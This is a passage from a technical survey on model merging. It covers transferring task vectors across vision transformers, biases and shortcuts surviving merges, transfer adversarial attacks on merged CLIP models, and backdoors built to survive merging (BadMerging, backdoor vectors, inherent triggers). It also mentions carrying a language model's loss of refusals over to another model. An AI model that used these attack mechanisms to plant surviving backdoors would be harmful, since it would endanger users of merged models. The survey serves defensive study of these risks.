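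The gains were larger when Rinaldi and colleagues used ten labelled images per class to learn a separate coefficient for each layer. TransFusion then raised accuracy by 10.00 points on EuroSAT and 6.80 on GTSRB. But the unpermuted vectors gained 7.93 and 4.70 points with the same tuning, so most of the improvement on those two tasks came from the labelled images. Permutation mattered more on SVHN, where accuracy rose by 10.52 points with it and fell by 15.98 without it.

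### Keeping the entries that suit the new model

Gradient-sign masking, or GradFix, leaves the order of the weights alone and removes the parts of τ_A that seem likely to harm B. It computes the gradient g of B's error on a few labelled images from the task and keeps an entry of τ_A only if it has the same sign as the matching entry of −g, the direction that lowers the error:

θ_new = θ_B + λ(m ⊙ τ_A).

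The mask m is 1 for the entries to keep and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, if τ_A = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and g = (−0.5, −0.4, −0.1), all three weights should rise to reduce the error, so the mask removes the negative second entry. For small weight changes, the error changes by about the sum of each weight change times its gradient, which is −0.09 for the full vector and −0.13 for the masked one.

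A gradient computed from only a few images is noisy, so GradFix computes it for each image separately and takes a majority vote on the sign of every entry. If the images are independent and each gives the right sign with probability p above one half, the chance that a vote among N images gives the wrong sign is at most exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For p = 0.6, this bound is 37% with 50 images and 2% with 200.

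Rinaldi and colleagues compared the method with training B on the same images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the five datasets for ViT-B/16.

| Labelled images per class | One training step on B | GradFix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.89 | 64.45 |
| 2 | 62.29 | 65.96 |
| 5 | 64.95 | 67.57 |
| 50 | 66.26 | 68.15 |

With one, two and five images per class, GradFix recovers 25%, 29% and 33% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and it hardly improves with more than five. One image per class means ten images for EuroSAT and 47 for DTD. For two images per class, the accuracies on the individual datasets average 65.90% rather than 65.96%.

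The "few-shot fine-tuning" baseline is weak because it takes only one training step, at a learning rate of 0.00001, and someone with 50 labelled images per class would normally train for much longer. On ViT-L/14, even that one step was slightly better than GradFix with 20 or more images per class. GradFix also needs additional labelled images to choose λ, and it is sensitive to that choice.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak, because any vector with this mask, even a random one, lowers B's error if λ is small enough. When Rinaldi and colleagues tried random vectors with the same mean and spread as τ_A, accuracy stayed between 54.8% and 55.3%. Something in τ_A beyond its mean and spread therefore matters. It could be the task's direction or something coarser, such as which weights changed most.

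GradFix can also transfer a merged task vector. Combining the five task vectors by task arithmetic and adding the result to B gave 54.73%, almost the same as B alone. Masking the combined vector according to a vote across the tasks raised this to 65.05%.

### Rotating the vector into a wider model

Permutation and masking both require A and B to have the same shape. Theseus, which Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, introduced in February 2026, removes that restriction by aligning the models' activations. It has four steps:

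1. Run a small set of images from the task through both base models and record the activations that enter and leave each layer.
2. For each layer, find the matrix R_in that brings A's input activations as close as possible to B's, and the matrix R_out that does the same for the outputs.
3. Convert the layer's task vector with τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in.
4. Multiply τ_B by λ and add it to B.

The second step is a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes. If X_A and X_B hold the two models' activations for the same images, it minimises

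‖X_A R − X_B‖², subject to RRᵀ = I.

The condition on the right lets R rotate A's features but not stretch them. In the earlier example, R has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and maps A's "round" feature to B's. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the SVD X_AᵀX_B = UΣVᵀ. TSV makes its directions perpendicular in much the same way. If B is wider than A, R has more columns than rows and places A's features inside B's larger space.

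Banning stretching matters because a small set of images barely uses some directions, which an unrestricted fit can magnify enormously. With 32 images, an unrestricted fit lowered B's average accuracy from 58.76% to 42.38%, while Theseus raised it to 64.59%. Applying Theseus's rotations to a random vector gave 59.13%, so the gain came from the task vector.

The alignment images don't need labels. Rinaldi and colleagues did use labelled images to choose λ, but results were fairly stable across a range of values. In the tests between models of the same shape, setting λ to 1 gave 71.21%, compared with 54.54% for GradFix at the same setting.

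Theseus can also start from a model with fewer layers if the developer first adds layers to it. To move vectors from the 12 blocks of ViT-B/16 to the 24 of ViT-L/14, Rinaldi and colleagues added a block after each existing one, mostly by averaging the weights of neighbouring blocks. The expanded model had an accuracy of only 8.5%, but the vectors made from it raised ViT-L/14's accuracy from 73.63% to 80.24%, about a third of the way to that of full fine-tuning.

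### Aligning gradients as well as activations

BiCo, which Son and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses the same conversion formula but estimates R_out differently. The reason lies in how training forms a task vector. Let x be the input to a layer, written as a row of numbers, and let g now be the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. In plain gradient descent, one step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηgᵀx. If g = (2, −1) and x = (3, 0), for example, gᵀx is a matrix with the rows (6, 0) and (−3, 0). Over the whole of fine-tuning,

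τ = −Σₜ ηₜ gₜᵀxₜ.

One side of the task vector therefore consists of input activations and the other of output gradients. Theseus aligns the gradient side using output activations, while BiCo uses the gradients themselves, computed once at each model's base weights. The formula is only approximate for real task vectors because AdamW, the usual training algorithm, rescales the step for each weight.

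Computing those gradients requires labels, because the error is measured against them. BiCo needs no further labelled images, because it does not tune λ.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the eight tasks. All transfers start from ViT-B/16. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the gain from fine-tuning B that the transfer recovers.

| New model B | Method | Images for alignment | B before | B after | B fine-tuned | Share recovered |
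|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Theseus | 1 per class | 60.31 | 71.40 | 92.32 | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | Theseus | 2 per class | 60.31 | 73.76 | 92.32 | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Theseus | 5 per class | 60.31 | 73.73 | 92.32 | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | BiCo | 1 per class | 62.19 | 75.51 | 92.88 | 43% |
| ViT-B/16 | BiCo | 2 per class | 62.19 | 77.73 | 92.88 | 51% |
| ViT-B/16 | BiCo | 5 per class | 62.19 | 80.00 | 92.88 | 58% |
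| Wider ViT-B/16+ | Theseus | 32 in total | 58.76 | 64.59 | 90.39 | 18% |
| Wider ViT-B/16+ | Theseus | 1,600 in total | 58.76 | 69.48 | 90.39 | 34% |
| Wider ViT-B/16+ | BiCo | 10 in total | 57.66 | 61.72 | 92.90 | 12% |
| Wider ViT-B/16+ | BiCo | 100 in total | 57.66 | 76.54 | 92.90 | 54% |

The first three shares may be a few points too high. The Theseus study's accuracies for the unmodified ViT-B/16 on Cars, MNIST and SUN397 are 2 to 9 points lower than those Son and colleagues measured for what should be the same model.

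BiCo works best when it aligns both the inputs and the output gradients. With 100 images and a B of the same shape, aligning both gave 79.66%, aligning only the output gradients gave 70.45%, and aligning only the inputs gave 61.18%, slightly worse than leaving B unchanged. Results were also worse when the images covered fewer classes. On the wider model, 100 random images gave 76.54%, 100 from half of the classes gave 70.31%, and 100 from a single class gave 66.02%.

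BiCo also scored higher than training B on the same images (78.53% against 67.16% on the wider model with five images per class), but that training lasted only one step, as in the GradFix comparison.

A developer who has the full training data can still benefit from using a converted vector as a starting point. With Theseus's vector already added, B needed only 50 steps of fine-tuning to reach the accuracy that otherwise took 150.

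### Copying the effect instead of the weights

The newest method, ARIADNE, builds a new task vector for B instead of converting τ_A. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, pair each block of B with a block at about the same relative depth in A. They run images through A before and after fine-tuning, record how the output of A's block changes, and rotate that change into B's coordinates. A regression then finds the adjustment to one weight matrix in B's block that best reproduces the change. The method needs unlabelled images to build the task vector and labelled images to choose its scale.

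With ten batches of images, ARIADNE used task vectors from ViT-B/16 to raise ViT-L/14's accuracy from 73.87% to 84.54%. In the opposite direction, it raised ViT-B/16 from 66.95% to 78.96%. These gains are about half those from fine-tuning. Aligning with gradients, which requires labels, raised the results to 86.50% for ViT-L/14 and 82.29% for ViT-B/16. ARIADNE can also transfer a merged model. Transferring a TSV merge of all eight tasks from ViT-B/16 raised ViT-L/14 to 79.11%.

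The ranking of the methods is less certain than these numbers imply, because each study found its own method to be the best. In the ARIADNE study, Theseus and BiCo raised ViT-L/14 by only 1.72 and 3.18 points with the same ten batches. In their own studies, they raised accuracy from about 73% to 80.24% and 83.18%, respectively. Son and colleagues got 61.47% from Theseus on the wider model with 100 images, less than its developers got with 32. Differences in tuning may explain part of these gaps.

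### Hidden behaviours

None of these five studies tested whether a backdoor survives the move to a different base model. In the closest experiment, ARIADNE transferred a language model's loss of refusals to a model of a different size, but that change was overt rather than hidden. Son and colleagues warn that biases and unsafe behaviours in the source model may carry over.

Judging by how the methods work, some are more likely than others to transfer a backdoor. Theseus and BiCo rotate the whole task vector, so any backdoor in it should move too, unless the trigger relies on features that the alignment images rarely contain. GradFix discards many entries, but it chooses which to discard by their effect on clean images, and this may not weaken a backdoor. ARIADNE may be the least likely to transfer one, since it copies only the changes that appear on its own images, and a well-hidden backdoor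 has little effect on images without the trigger.

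## Biases, shortcuts and adversarial weaknesses in merged models

Ordinary training can leave a model with unwanted behaviour even when no attacker has planted a backdoor. For example, photographs of skis usually show people too, so a network may learn to recognise skis partly by the person wearing them. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means is called a shortcut, or spurious feature.

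### Biases from the base model

Every merge starts from the base model's weights, so the base model's biases are the first concern. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether such biases survive fine-tuning, but they did not merge any models.

Models pre-trained on ImageNet associate round yellow shapes with the class "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with no tennis-ball class, and then pasted a yellow circle onto the test images. The circle skewed the fine-tuned model's answers towards certain classes, while a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread its answers almost evenly over the ten classes. The bias therefore came from pre-training, and fine-tuning did not remove it.

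They explain this with a linear classifier. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of the current image, so the weight on a feature never changes if no fine-tuning image contains that feature. Suppose a base model has a weight of 1.0 on a useful shape and 2.0 on yellow circles. Fine-tuning on images without yellow circles might raise the first weight to 1.5, but the second stays at 2.0, so the task vector is (0.5, 0). The bias doesn't appear in the task vector, but any model merged from such vectors has it at full strength because the merge adds them to the base weights. In a deep network, features share weights, so fine-tuning or merging could accidentally change a bias.

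Balancing the fine-tuning data can help remove a bias inherited from the base model. Salman and colleagues gave a base model an artificial bias, then fine-tuned it on data in which the biased feature was spread evenly across the classes. The bias disappeared when they trained all the layers, but not when they retrained only the last one. Most CLIP source models come from training the whole image encoder, which is the more favourable case, but developers can only balance the data against a bias they know about.

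### Shortcuts that only one source model has

Merging is more likely to remove a shortcut if only one source model learned it in fine-tuning. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, found that averaging models keeps the knowledge they share and tends to lose knowledge found in only one of them.

Their experiments used language models. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and inserted special tokens into some reviews so that a simple rule predicted the label, such as which of two tokens came first. They trained each model until it followed its rule on more than 95% of test examples, then averaged six models, each with a different shortcut. The averaged model did about as well as guessing on all six shortcuts and better than the individual models on ordinary reviews. A single model trained on all the data lost only a few of the shortcuts.

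In a further test, Zaman and colleagues averaged two models that had one shortcut in common and one each of their own. The averaged model kept the common shortcut, with a small loss of accuracy, and mostly lost the other two. They also estimated which weights mattered for each ability. Shared abilities relied on similar weights in both models, while unshared abilities relied on different weights. This fits the idea that averaging dilutes a change present in only one model.

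Averaging also weakened less artificial behaviours. Averaging a gender-biased tweet classifier with an age-biased one reduced the biases by up to 68% without making classification worse. Averaged language models leaked less of the text they had memorised in training.

*Fuse to Forget* has a close counterpart in vision. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) starts all its models from one network pre-trained on ordinary images. During fine-tuning, each image has a one-half probability of containing an added visual cue, such as a coloured patch, so the models learn both the cue and the general features of the images. The paper gives two models either the same cue in the same place or different cues, then tracks each cue while interpolating between the two sets of weights. The "forgetting" in the title refers to the loss of cues that only one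 model had learned. Real shortcuts may not fade as cleanly, because a patch in the top-left corner is much simpler than a shortcut such as the people in pictures of skis.

The evidence on memorised images comes from image generators. *Diffusion Soup* (2024) randomly split a set of Pokémon pictures into two halves and fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each. Both models reproduced some of their training pictures. Averaging their weights produced a model that kept the drawing style shared by both halves but did not reproduce the training pictures.

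The explanation is that averaging the weights approximately multiplies the two models' probabilities and takes the square root:

p(x) ∝ √( p₁(x) · p₂(x) ).

If the first model produces a memorised picture 1 time in 100 and the second 1 time in 100 million, the square root of the product is 1 in 100,000, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The probability isn't reduced in this way for a picture that both models have memorised. The approximation assumes that fine-tuning changes the network almost linearly, which isn't true of CLIP, so the formula is only a rough guide for other models.

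### Gaps between groups of people

Results on demographic bias in vision are harder to interpret. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-B/16 to judge from a photograph whether a person was over 30. They fine-tuned one model on all racial groups together. They also fine-tuned a separate model on each group and merged the resulting task vectors.

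The merged model treated the groups more alike. The largest gap between groups in the share of people classified as over 30 was 24 to 29 percentage points, compared with 34 to 39 for the jointly trained model (ranges are 95% confidence intervals). The largest gap in error rates was 17 to 23 points, compared with 18 to 27, a less clear reduction. But accuracy also fell, from about 85% to about 73%. A model that classified everyone as young would have no gaps, so smaller gaps in a much less accurate model are weak evidence of fairness. A gap in the share classified as over 30 may also reflect real age differences between the groups.

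Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also took a language model trained to detect hate speech and added the task vector for one group at a time. The vector for texts about men narrowed the gaps between groups, but the one for Native Americans widened them, so merging is not a dependable way to reduce such bias.

### Adversarial examples that transfer

Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that a model can have even when nobody has tampered with its training. Each is an image x̃ = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is a change too small for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. Researchers usually keep δ small by limiting the change in each pixel's value to a fixed amount ε.

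Computing a good δ normally requires the model's weights. But an adversarial example made for one model often fools another that does the same task. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ on a model they have, called the surrogate, and sends the altered image to the target. Merging makes surrogates easy to find, since the base model is usually public and the source models often are too. An attacker could also upload a source model, hoping that a developer will merge it.

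*Merge Now, Regret Later* (Gangwal and Sharma, 2025) measured this risk for CLIP ViT-B/32 in 336 settings, combining 8 merging methods, 7 datasets and 6 attacks. The methods were simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging, each with and without "representation surgery", a small trained correction that moves the merged model's features closer to those of each source model. The datasets were the usual eight without SUN397.

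They report a relative success rate of more than 95%. To get this number, they first measure how often the altered images change the answers of the surrogate itself, then how often they change the answers of the merged models, and divide:

relative success = (average success on the merged models) / (success on the surrogate).

A value of 100% therefore means that the attack works as well on the merged models as on the surrogate, not that it always works. The table shows the strongest attack with the base model as surrogate. All figures are percentages. The averages over merged models are calculated from the results for the eight methods.

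| Dataset | Success on the base model itself | On the unmerged fine-tuned model | On the merged models | Relative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 87.6 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 100 |
| MNIST | 94.2 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 56 |
| EuroSAT | 62.1 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 112 |
| GTSRB | 80.0 | 30.5 | 62.0 | 77 |
| SVHN | 89.9 | 20.2 | 55.5 | 62 |
| RESISC45 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 74.5 | 98 |
| DTD | 32.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 194 |

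With a fine-tuned source model as surrogate, relative success was between 95% and 100% on every dataset, and the attack changed about 95% of the merged models' answers. The average relative success over both surrogates was 98.5%, but it falls to about 91% without the 194% for DTD, where the attack happened to work badly on the surrogate.

A relative success near 100% shows that merging gives no protection, but not that it does any harm. The third and fourth columns give better evidence of harm. On average, images made on the base model changed 50% of the unmerged fine-tuned models' answers and 67% of the merged models' answers, probably because a merged model contains only part of each task vector and so stays closer to the base model. However, the measure counts every changed answer as a success, even if the original answer was wrong. Merged models make more mistakes to begin with, and their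 answers may be easier to change.

Simple averaging was the most vulnerable of the four basic methods, although it was also the least accurate. Gangwal and Sharma attribute this to cross-task linearity. If the averaged model's output is close to the average of the source models' outputs, a change that fools one source model also tends to push the averaged model towards error. AdaMerging was much more vulnerable than task arithmetic and slightly more vulnerable than TIES. Representation surgery made attacks from the base model less successful and most of the stronger attacks from source models more successful. This is expected, because the correction moves the merged model away from the base model and towards the source models.

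The choice of surrogate mattered most when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. In that case, relative success was 0.14% when the surrogate was the base model and 80.55% when it was a fine-tuned source model. Developers who merge public checkpoints and say which ones they used therefore give attackers useful information.

Defending against the attack by compressing the images, reducing their colour depth or adding a little noise made no significant difference. Averaging the predictions over 30 crops of each image reduced the attack's success rate modestly, but it also lowered accuracy and required running the model 30 times per image.

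These results revise the same researchers' earlier suggestion, based on a short study of two merging methods and three datasets, that merging alone provides some robustness to adversarial examples. Others had said that merging also protects against backdoors, since averaging can weaken them.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Merging a fine-tuned model with its base model can make it more robust to unintended changes in its input images. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) averaged the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. On images that differed systematically from the training data, the merged model was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet itself.

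*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) attributes the gain from averaging to differences between the two models' shortcuts. In its example, the base model relies on two useful features and four spurious ones, and the fine-tuned model on one useful feature and six other spurious ones. The fine-tuned model does better on familiar images because it has seven features to use instead of six, but worse on unfamiliar images because more of its features mislead it. The average of the two models does well on unfamiliar images because different spurious features tend to cause different mistakes.

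Merges of several tasks are more fragile. Xie and Lyu corrupted 20% of the test images for the eight CLIP tasks with noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage. They applied one kind of damage per image at the mildest level and up to eight at the most severe. Their method, BD-Merging, uses a small network to choose the merging coefficients for each image. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/32.

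| Method | Clean | Mild | Medium | Severe | Share of accuracy lost at severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 69.1 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 57.5 | 17 |
| TIES | 72.9 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 61.5 | 16 |
| AdaMerging, by layer | 74.3 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 61.2 | 18 |
| BD-Merging, by layer | 87.2 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 14 |

BD-Merging loses somewhat less accuracy than the others, but it already had most of its lead on clean images. The losses are large given that only a fifth of the test images are corrupted. Some are larger than is possible for a fixed model, whose accuracy can fall by at most 20 points when a fifth of the images are corrupted. AdaMerging, for example, fell by 21.8 points on EuroSAT.

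Jung and colleagues corrupted the images of four tasks and found that methods that set their coefficients without training lost far more accuracy than methods that learn from unlabelled test images. That seems to conflict with the table, where AdaMerging lost as much as task arithmetic. The results likely differ because Xie and Lyu learned AdaMerging's coefficients on a separate set of images, while Jung and colleagues let the methods adapt to the test images. Adaptation may help only if the developer already has images corrupted in the same way as those the model will be used on. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that biased source models can harm their own method, SyMerge, because it is trained to match those models' outputs.

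Task arithmetic and BD-Merging share AdaMerging's weakness on tasks outside the merge, even without corruption. In Xie and Lyu's tests on four such tasks, the base model scored 57.0%, task arithmetic 49.6% and BD-Merging 55.0%.

### Shared and unshared changes

The results on shortcuts, memorised images and transfer attacks fit one pattern: a merge preserves what its models have in common and weakens what only one of them has. Suppose that each task vector τᵢ is the sum of a part s that all source models share and a part uᵢ of its own. Adding T of them gives

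θ_merged = θ_pre + λT·s + λ·(u₁ + … + u_T).

With simple averaging, λ is 1/T, so the shared part keeps its full strength and each model's own part shrinks to 1/T of its original strength. With eight task vectors and λ = 0.3, the shared part grows to 2.4 times its original strength and each model's own part shrinks to 0.3 times. The base model's biases are in θ_pre, which λ doesn't scale. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so these factors indicate whether a behaviour gets stronger or weaker, but not by how much.

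None of these studies followed a natural bias of CLIP from the base model through a merge of several tasks. The shortcut experiments also averaged models that had all learned the same task, so the models shared the useful skill but not the shortcuts. In a merge of eight different tasks, the models largely don't share useful skills either. Methods designed to keep these separate skills, such as TSV and isotropic merging, might also preserve a shortcut that simple averaging would lose.

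## How backdoors pass from a source model into a merged model

Merging weakens many backdoors because usually only one source model has learned each one. The separate shortcuts in the averaging experiments weakened for the same reason. But an attacker who expects the merge can design a backdoor to survive it.

### What the attacker knows and wants

*BadMerging* (Zhang et al.) sets out the threat model that later studies have mostly followed. The attacker, one of several contributors, fine-tunes the public base model on a real task, plants a backdoor while doing so, and uploads a checkpoint that works well enough for people to want it. A developer then downloads it and merges it with models from honest contributors. The same attack could happen when companies each contribute a privately trained model to a shared one.

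The attacker has the base model and the data for their own task, and contributes only one model to the merge. They don't know which other models will be included, or which merging method and coefficients the developer will use. To succeed, they need the merged model to predict the target class when the trigger is present. Both the uploaded model and the merged model must also stay about as accurate on clean images as they would have been without the backdoor, or somebody may notice.

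An on-task attack causes errors on the attacker's own task, while an off-task attack does so on a task that someone else supplied. For example, a contributor could upload a model for CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects and animals, and make the merged model classify any traffic sign with a trigger as a stop sign, even though the traffic-sign model came from an honest contributor. This is possible because the text encoder is frozen, so an attacker needs only the class name to know which features the merged model will classify as a stop sign.

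Subtracting a stranger's task vector isn't necessarily safe either. *BADTV* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single vector can be harmful whether it is added or subtracted.

### Dilution

In symbols, the split that Zhu and colleagues use for the attacker's task vector τ_j is

τ_j = τ_clean + τ_backdoor.

Task arithmetic multiplies the whole vector by λ, so the merged model is

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ(τ_clean + the other task vectors) + λτ_backdoor.

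With λ = 0.3, the backdoor enters at 30% of its original strength. In a plain average of ten models it enters at 10%.

To estimate the backdoor part, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, fine-tune one model with the backdoor and another without it on the same task, then subtract the second from the first:

τ_backdoor = θ_backdoored − θ_clean.

They call the result a backdoor vector. It may also contain some of the ordinary variation between two training runs, so it doesn't isolate the backdoor perfectly. When they added a backdoor vector to a clean model and gradually raised its coefficient, accuracy on clean images stayed about the same while the attack success rate (ASR) rose steeply.

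An example with invented numbers shows why the rise can be steep. Suppose that on a typical image the true class leads the attacker's target class by 4 points, and that in the attacker's own model the trigger adds 10 points to the target class, which then leads by 6. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, the trigger adds only 3 points at λ = 0.3, and the true class still leads by 1. The attack succeeds on this image only when the coefficient is above 0.4.

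The real task goes through the same scaling, but CLIP can already do part of most tasks before fine-tuning, and the base weights enter the merge at full strength. If the other source models were trained on the same task, they also improve the merged model's performance on it. An arbitrary trigger, such as a yellow square, normally gets no such help, because the base model and the clean source models have learned no particular response to it.

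### Backdoors that survive rescaling

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether older backdoor attacks still work after merging. They planted backdoors in a CIFAR-100 model and merged it with five models without backdoors, for cars, indoor and outdoor scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. All the models were versions of CLIP ViT-B/32. The trigger covered 1% of the image in on-task attacks and 1.5% in off-task attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

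| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 28.3 |
| BadMerging, on-task | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 |
| BadMerging, off-task, a type of car | – | 96.3 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
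| BadMerging, off-task, stop sign | – | 99.1 | 96.9 | 92.9 | 97.9 |

Most of the older attacks worked almost perfectly on the uploaded model but almost never on the merged one. The best of them, Dynamic Backdoor, still had an attack success rate below 30% after merging. The attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for merging succeeded about 90% of the time or more with every merging method, including against tasks from honest contributors. Checking clean accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. With task arithmetic, the merged model averaged 76.4% on the six tasks with the on-task backdoor and 76.5% without it.

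The proposed explanation concerns the image encoder's features. With an ordinary backdoor and a coefficient of 1, images containing the trigger form a tight cluster that the model classifies as the target class. As the coefficient falls, each image's features move steadily back to where its real content would put them. This resembles cross-task linearity, in which mixing weights roughly mixes features. A backdoor therefore tends to survive any coefficient between 0 and 1 if its trigger shifts features towards the target class both at 1 and at 0, where the attacker's model contributes nothing. Older attacks generally do this only at 1.

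Adding more benign models to the merge lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only slowly. The on-task ASR was 100% with two tasks, 98.1% with six and 92.5% with eight. On the larger ViT-L/14, it fell by about 8 to 10 points. A single uploaded model could also carry many backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. With 15 backdoors, the average ASR was still 96.5%.

Keeping the merge recipe secret would offer little protection. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker access to the other contributors' task vectors, the attack success rate rose only from 98.1% to 100% for the on-task attack and from 96.3% to 97.9% for the off-task attack.

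Because a backdoor can survive merging, a model's owner could plant a harmless one as a watermark and later use it to check whether someone else's merged model contains their work.

### Weaknesses that the base model already has

When the attacker's task vector has a coefficient of 0, a trigger can work only if the rest of the merged model is already vulnerable to it. Pawlak and colleagues call such triggers inherent, because they exploit weaknesses of the base model, much as adversarial examples do. They use "injected" for arbitrary patterns that only the attacker's training connects to the target class. Every contributor needs a copy of the base model, so the attacker can search it for inherent triggers.

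In the invented example, suppose an inherent trigger adds 5 points to the target class in the base model and 10 in the attacker's model. If the effect changes linearly with λ between the two, the trigger adds 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 points at λ = 0.3, which is more than the true class's lead of 4. It adds 5.5 points even at λ = 0.1. Reducing the attacker's coefficient can't bring the effect below the base model's 5 points.

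Clean task vectors can reduce those 5 points, but mainly if they are for the same task. Comparing two tests in *BadMerging* shows this. The table gives the ASR in per cent on CIFAR-100 images, with the same kind of inherent trigger, for each CIFAR-100 model that was merged with the five clean models for other tasks.

| CIFAR-100 source model | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
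| None | 96.4 | 98.3 | 95.9 | 97.2 |
| Trained without the backdoor | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 |
| Trained with the backdoor | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 |

The trigger still worked more than 95% of the time when the merge included no CIFAR-100 model, and so nothing from the attacker. Ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 corrected much of this weakness, but less with TIES and RegMean, probably because these methods left the merged model closer to the base. The backdoored model was therefore harmful mostly because it didn't correct the weakness, and just removing it from the merge would still leave the merged model vulnerable.

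The off-task attack depended more on the attacker's model. A trigger for one type of car had a 61.1% success rate on a task-arithmetic merge that included a clean car model but not the attacker's model. Adding the attacker's backdoored CIFAR-100 model raised the rate to 96.3%.

Pawlak and colleagues also found that inherent triggers had an effect in merges of only clean models, while injected triggers did not. The inherent triggers grew weaker as more models for the same task were added to the merge, but adding models for other tasks made little difference. This fits with the near-zero cosine similarity between the vectors of different tasks, though that is weak evidence by itself.

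Backdoor attacks are harder to carry out when many models for the same task are merged than when the models are for different tasks. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored ViT-B/32 with nine clean ones trained on the same data. The trigger injected by the BadNets attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while the BadMerging attack succeeded 27.3% and 84.0% of the time. When the other five models in a merge came from different tasks, with λ = 0.2, BadMerging succeeded 99.9% of the time on both datasets, and BadNets succeeded 2.0% and 0.7% of the time.

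The 27.3% is far below what Zhang and colleagues reported for merges of models for a single task, where BadMerging stayed above 90%. The two groups trained their models differently and chose different target classes. Pawlak and colleagues averaged over five classes, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so results for one class may not represent the attack well.

Model size also mattered. In merges of ten ViT-L/14 models for the same task, BadMerging succeeded less than 0.3% of the time. Pawlak and colleagues suspect this is because a trigger of 22 by 22 pixels fits inside one patch of ViT-B/32 but not inside the smaller patches of ViT-L/14. However, merging doesn't always weaken injected triggers. A strengthened version of BadNets succeeded 100% of the time in merges of six ViT-B/32 models, both for the same task and for different tasks, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

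Attacks with inherent triggers also resemble one another. The cosine similarity between backdoor vectors from separate attacks was 0.60 to 0.72 for BadMerging and 0.39 to 0.47 for BadNets. BadMerging's similarity was higher than the 0.54 to 0.56 between ordinary task vectors for the same task. Adding one attack's backdoor vector to a model often made another attack's trigger more effective, especially when the attacks differed only in random seed or trigger position. The effect was weaker when the attacks had different target classes or tasks. Two malicious contributors could therefore strengthen each other's backdoors without coordinating.

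### Backdoors that persist and backdoors that spread

BadMerging shows what a careful attacker can achieve, but a developer might also merge a checkpoint that an attacker backdoored without planning for it to be merged. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, tested this with TrojViT, an attack on single vision transformers. They merged six versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, including backdoored models for RESISC45 (aerial scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land use). They first measured what happens without a defence, then proposed one called Defense-Aware Merging.

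It distinguishes backdoor succession from backdoor transfer. In succession, the merged model keeps a backdoor on the task of the source model that introduced it. In transfer, the ASR also rises on tasks whose source models were clean. (Pawlak and colleagues instead use "backdoor transfer" for the effect of one attack's backdoor vector on another attack.) The table gives percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, six tasks | ASR, RESISC45 | ASR, EuroSAT | ASR, average of these two | ASR, SVHN | ASR, all six tasks |
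|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, all clean | 91.2 | 42.1 | 24.4 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 24.8 |
| Separate models, two backdoored | 89.4 | 98.4 | 100 | 99.2 | 36.2 | 46.8 |
| Simple averaging | 71.5 | 86.2 | 100 | 93.1 | 73.2 | 53.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 72.3 | 85.7 | 100 | 92.8 | 73.1 | 53.6 |
| TIES | 74.6 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.4 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| RegMean | 82.2 | 58.9 | 97.0 | 78.0 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
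| AdaMerging, by layer | 85.5 | 54.9 | 91.5 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 37.1 |

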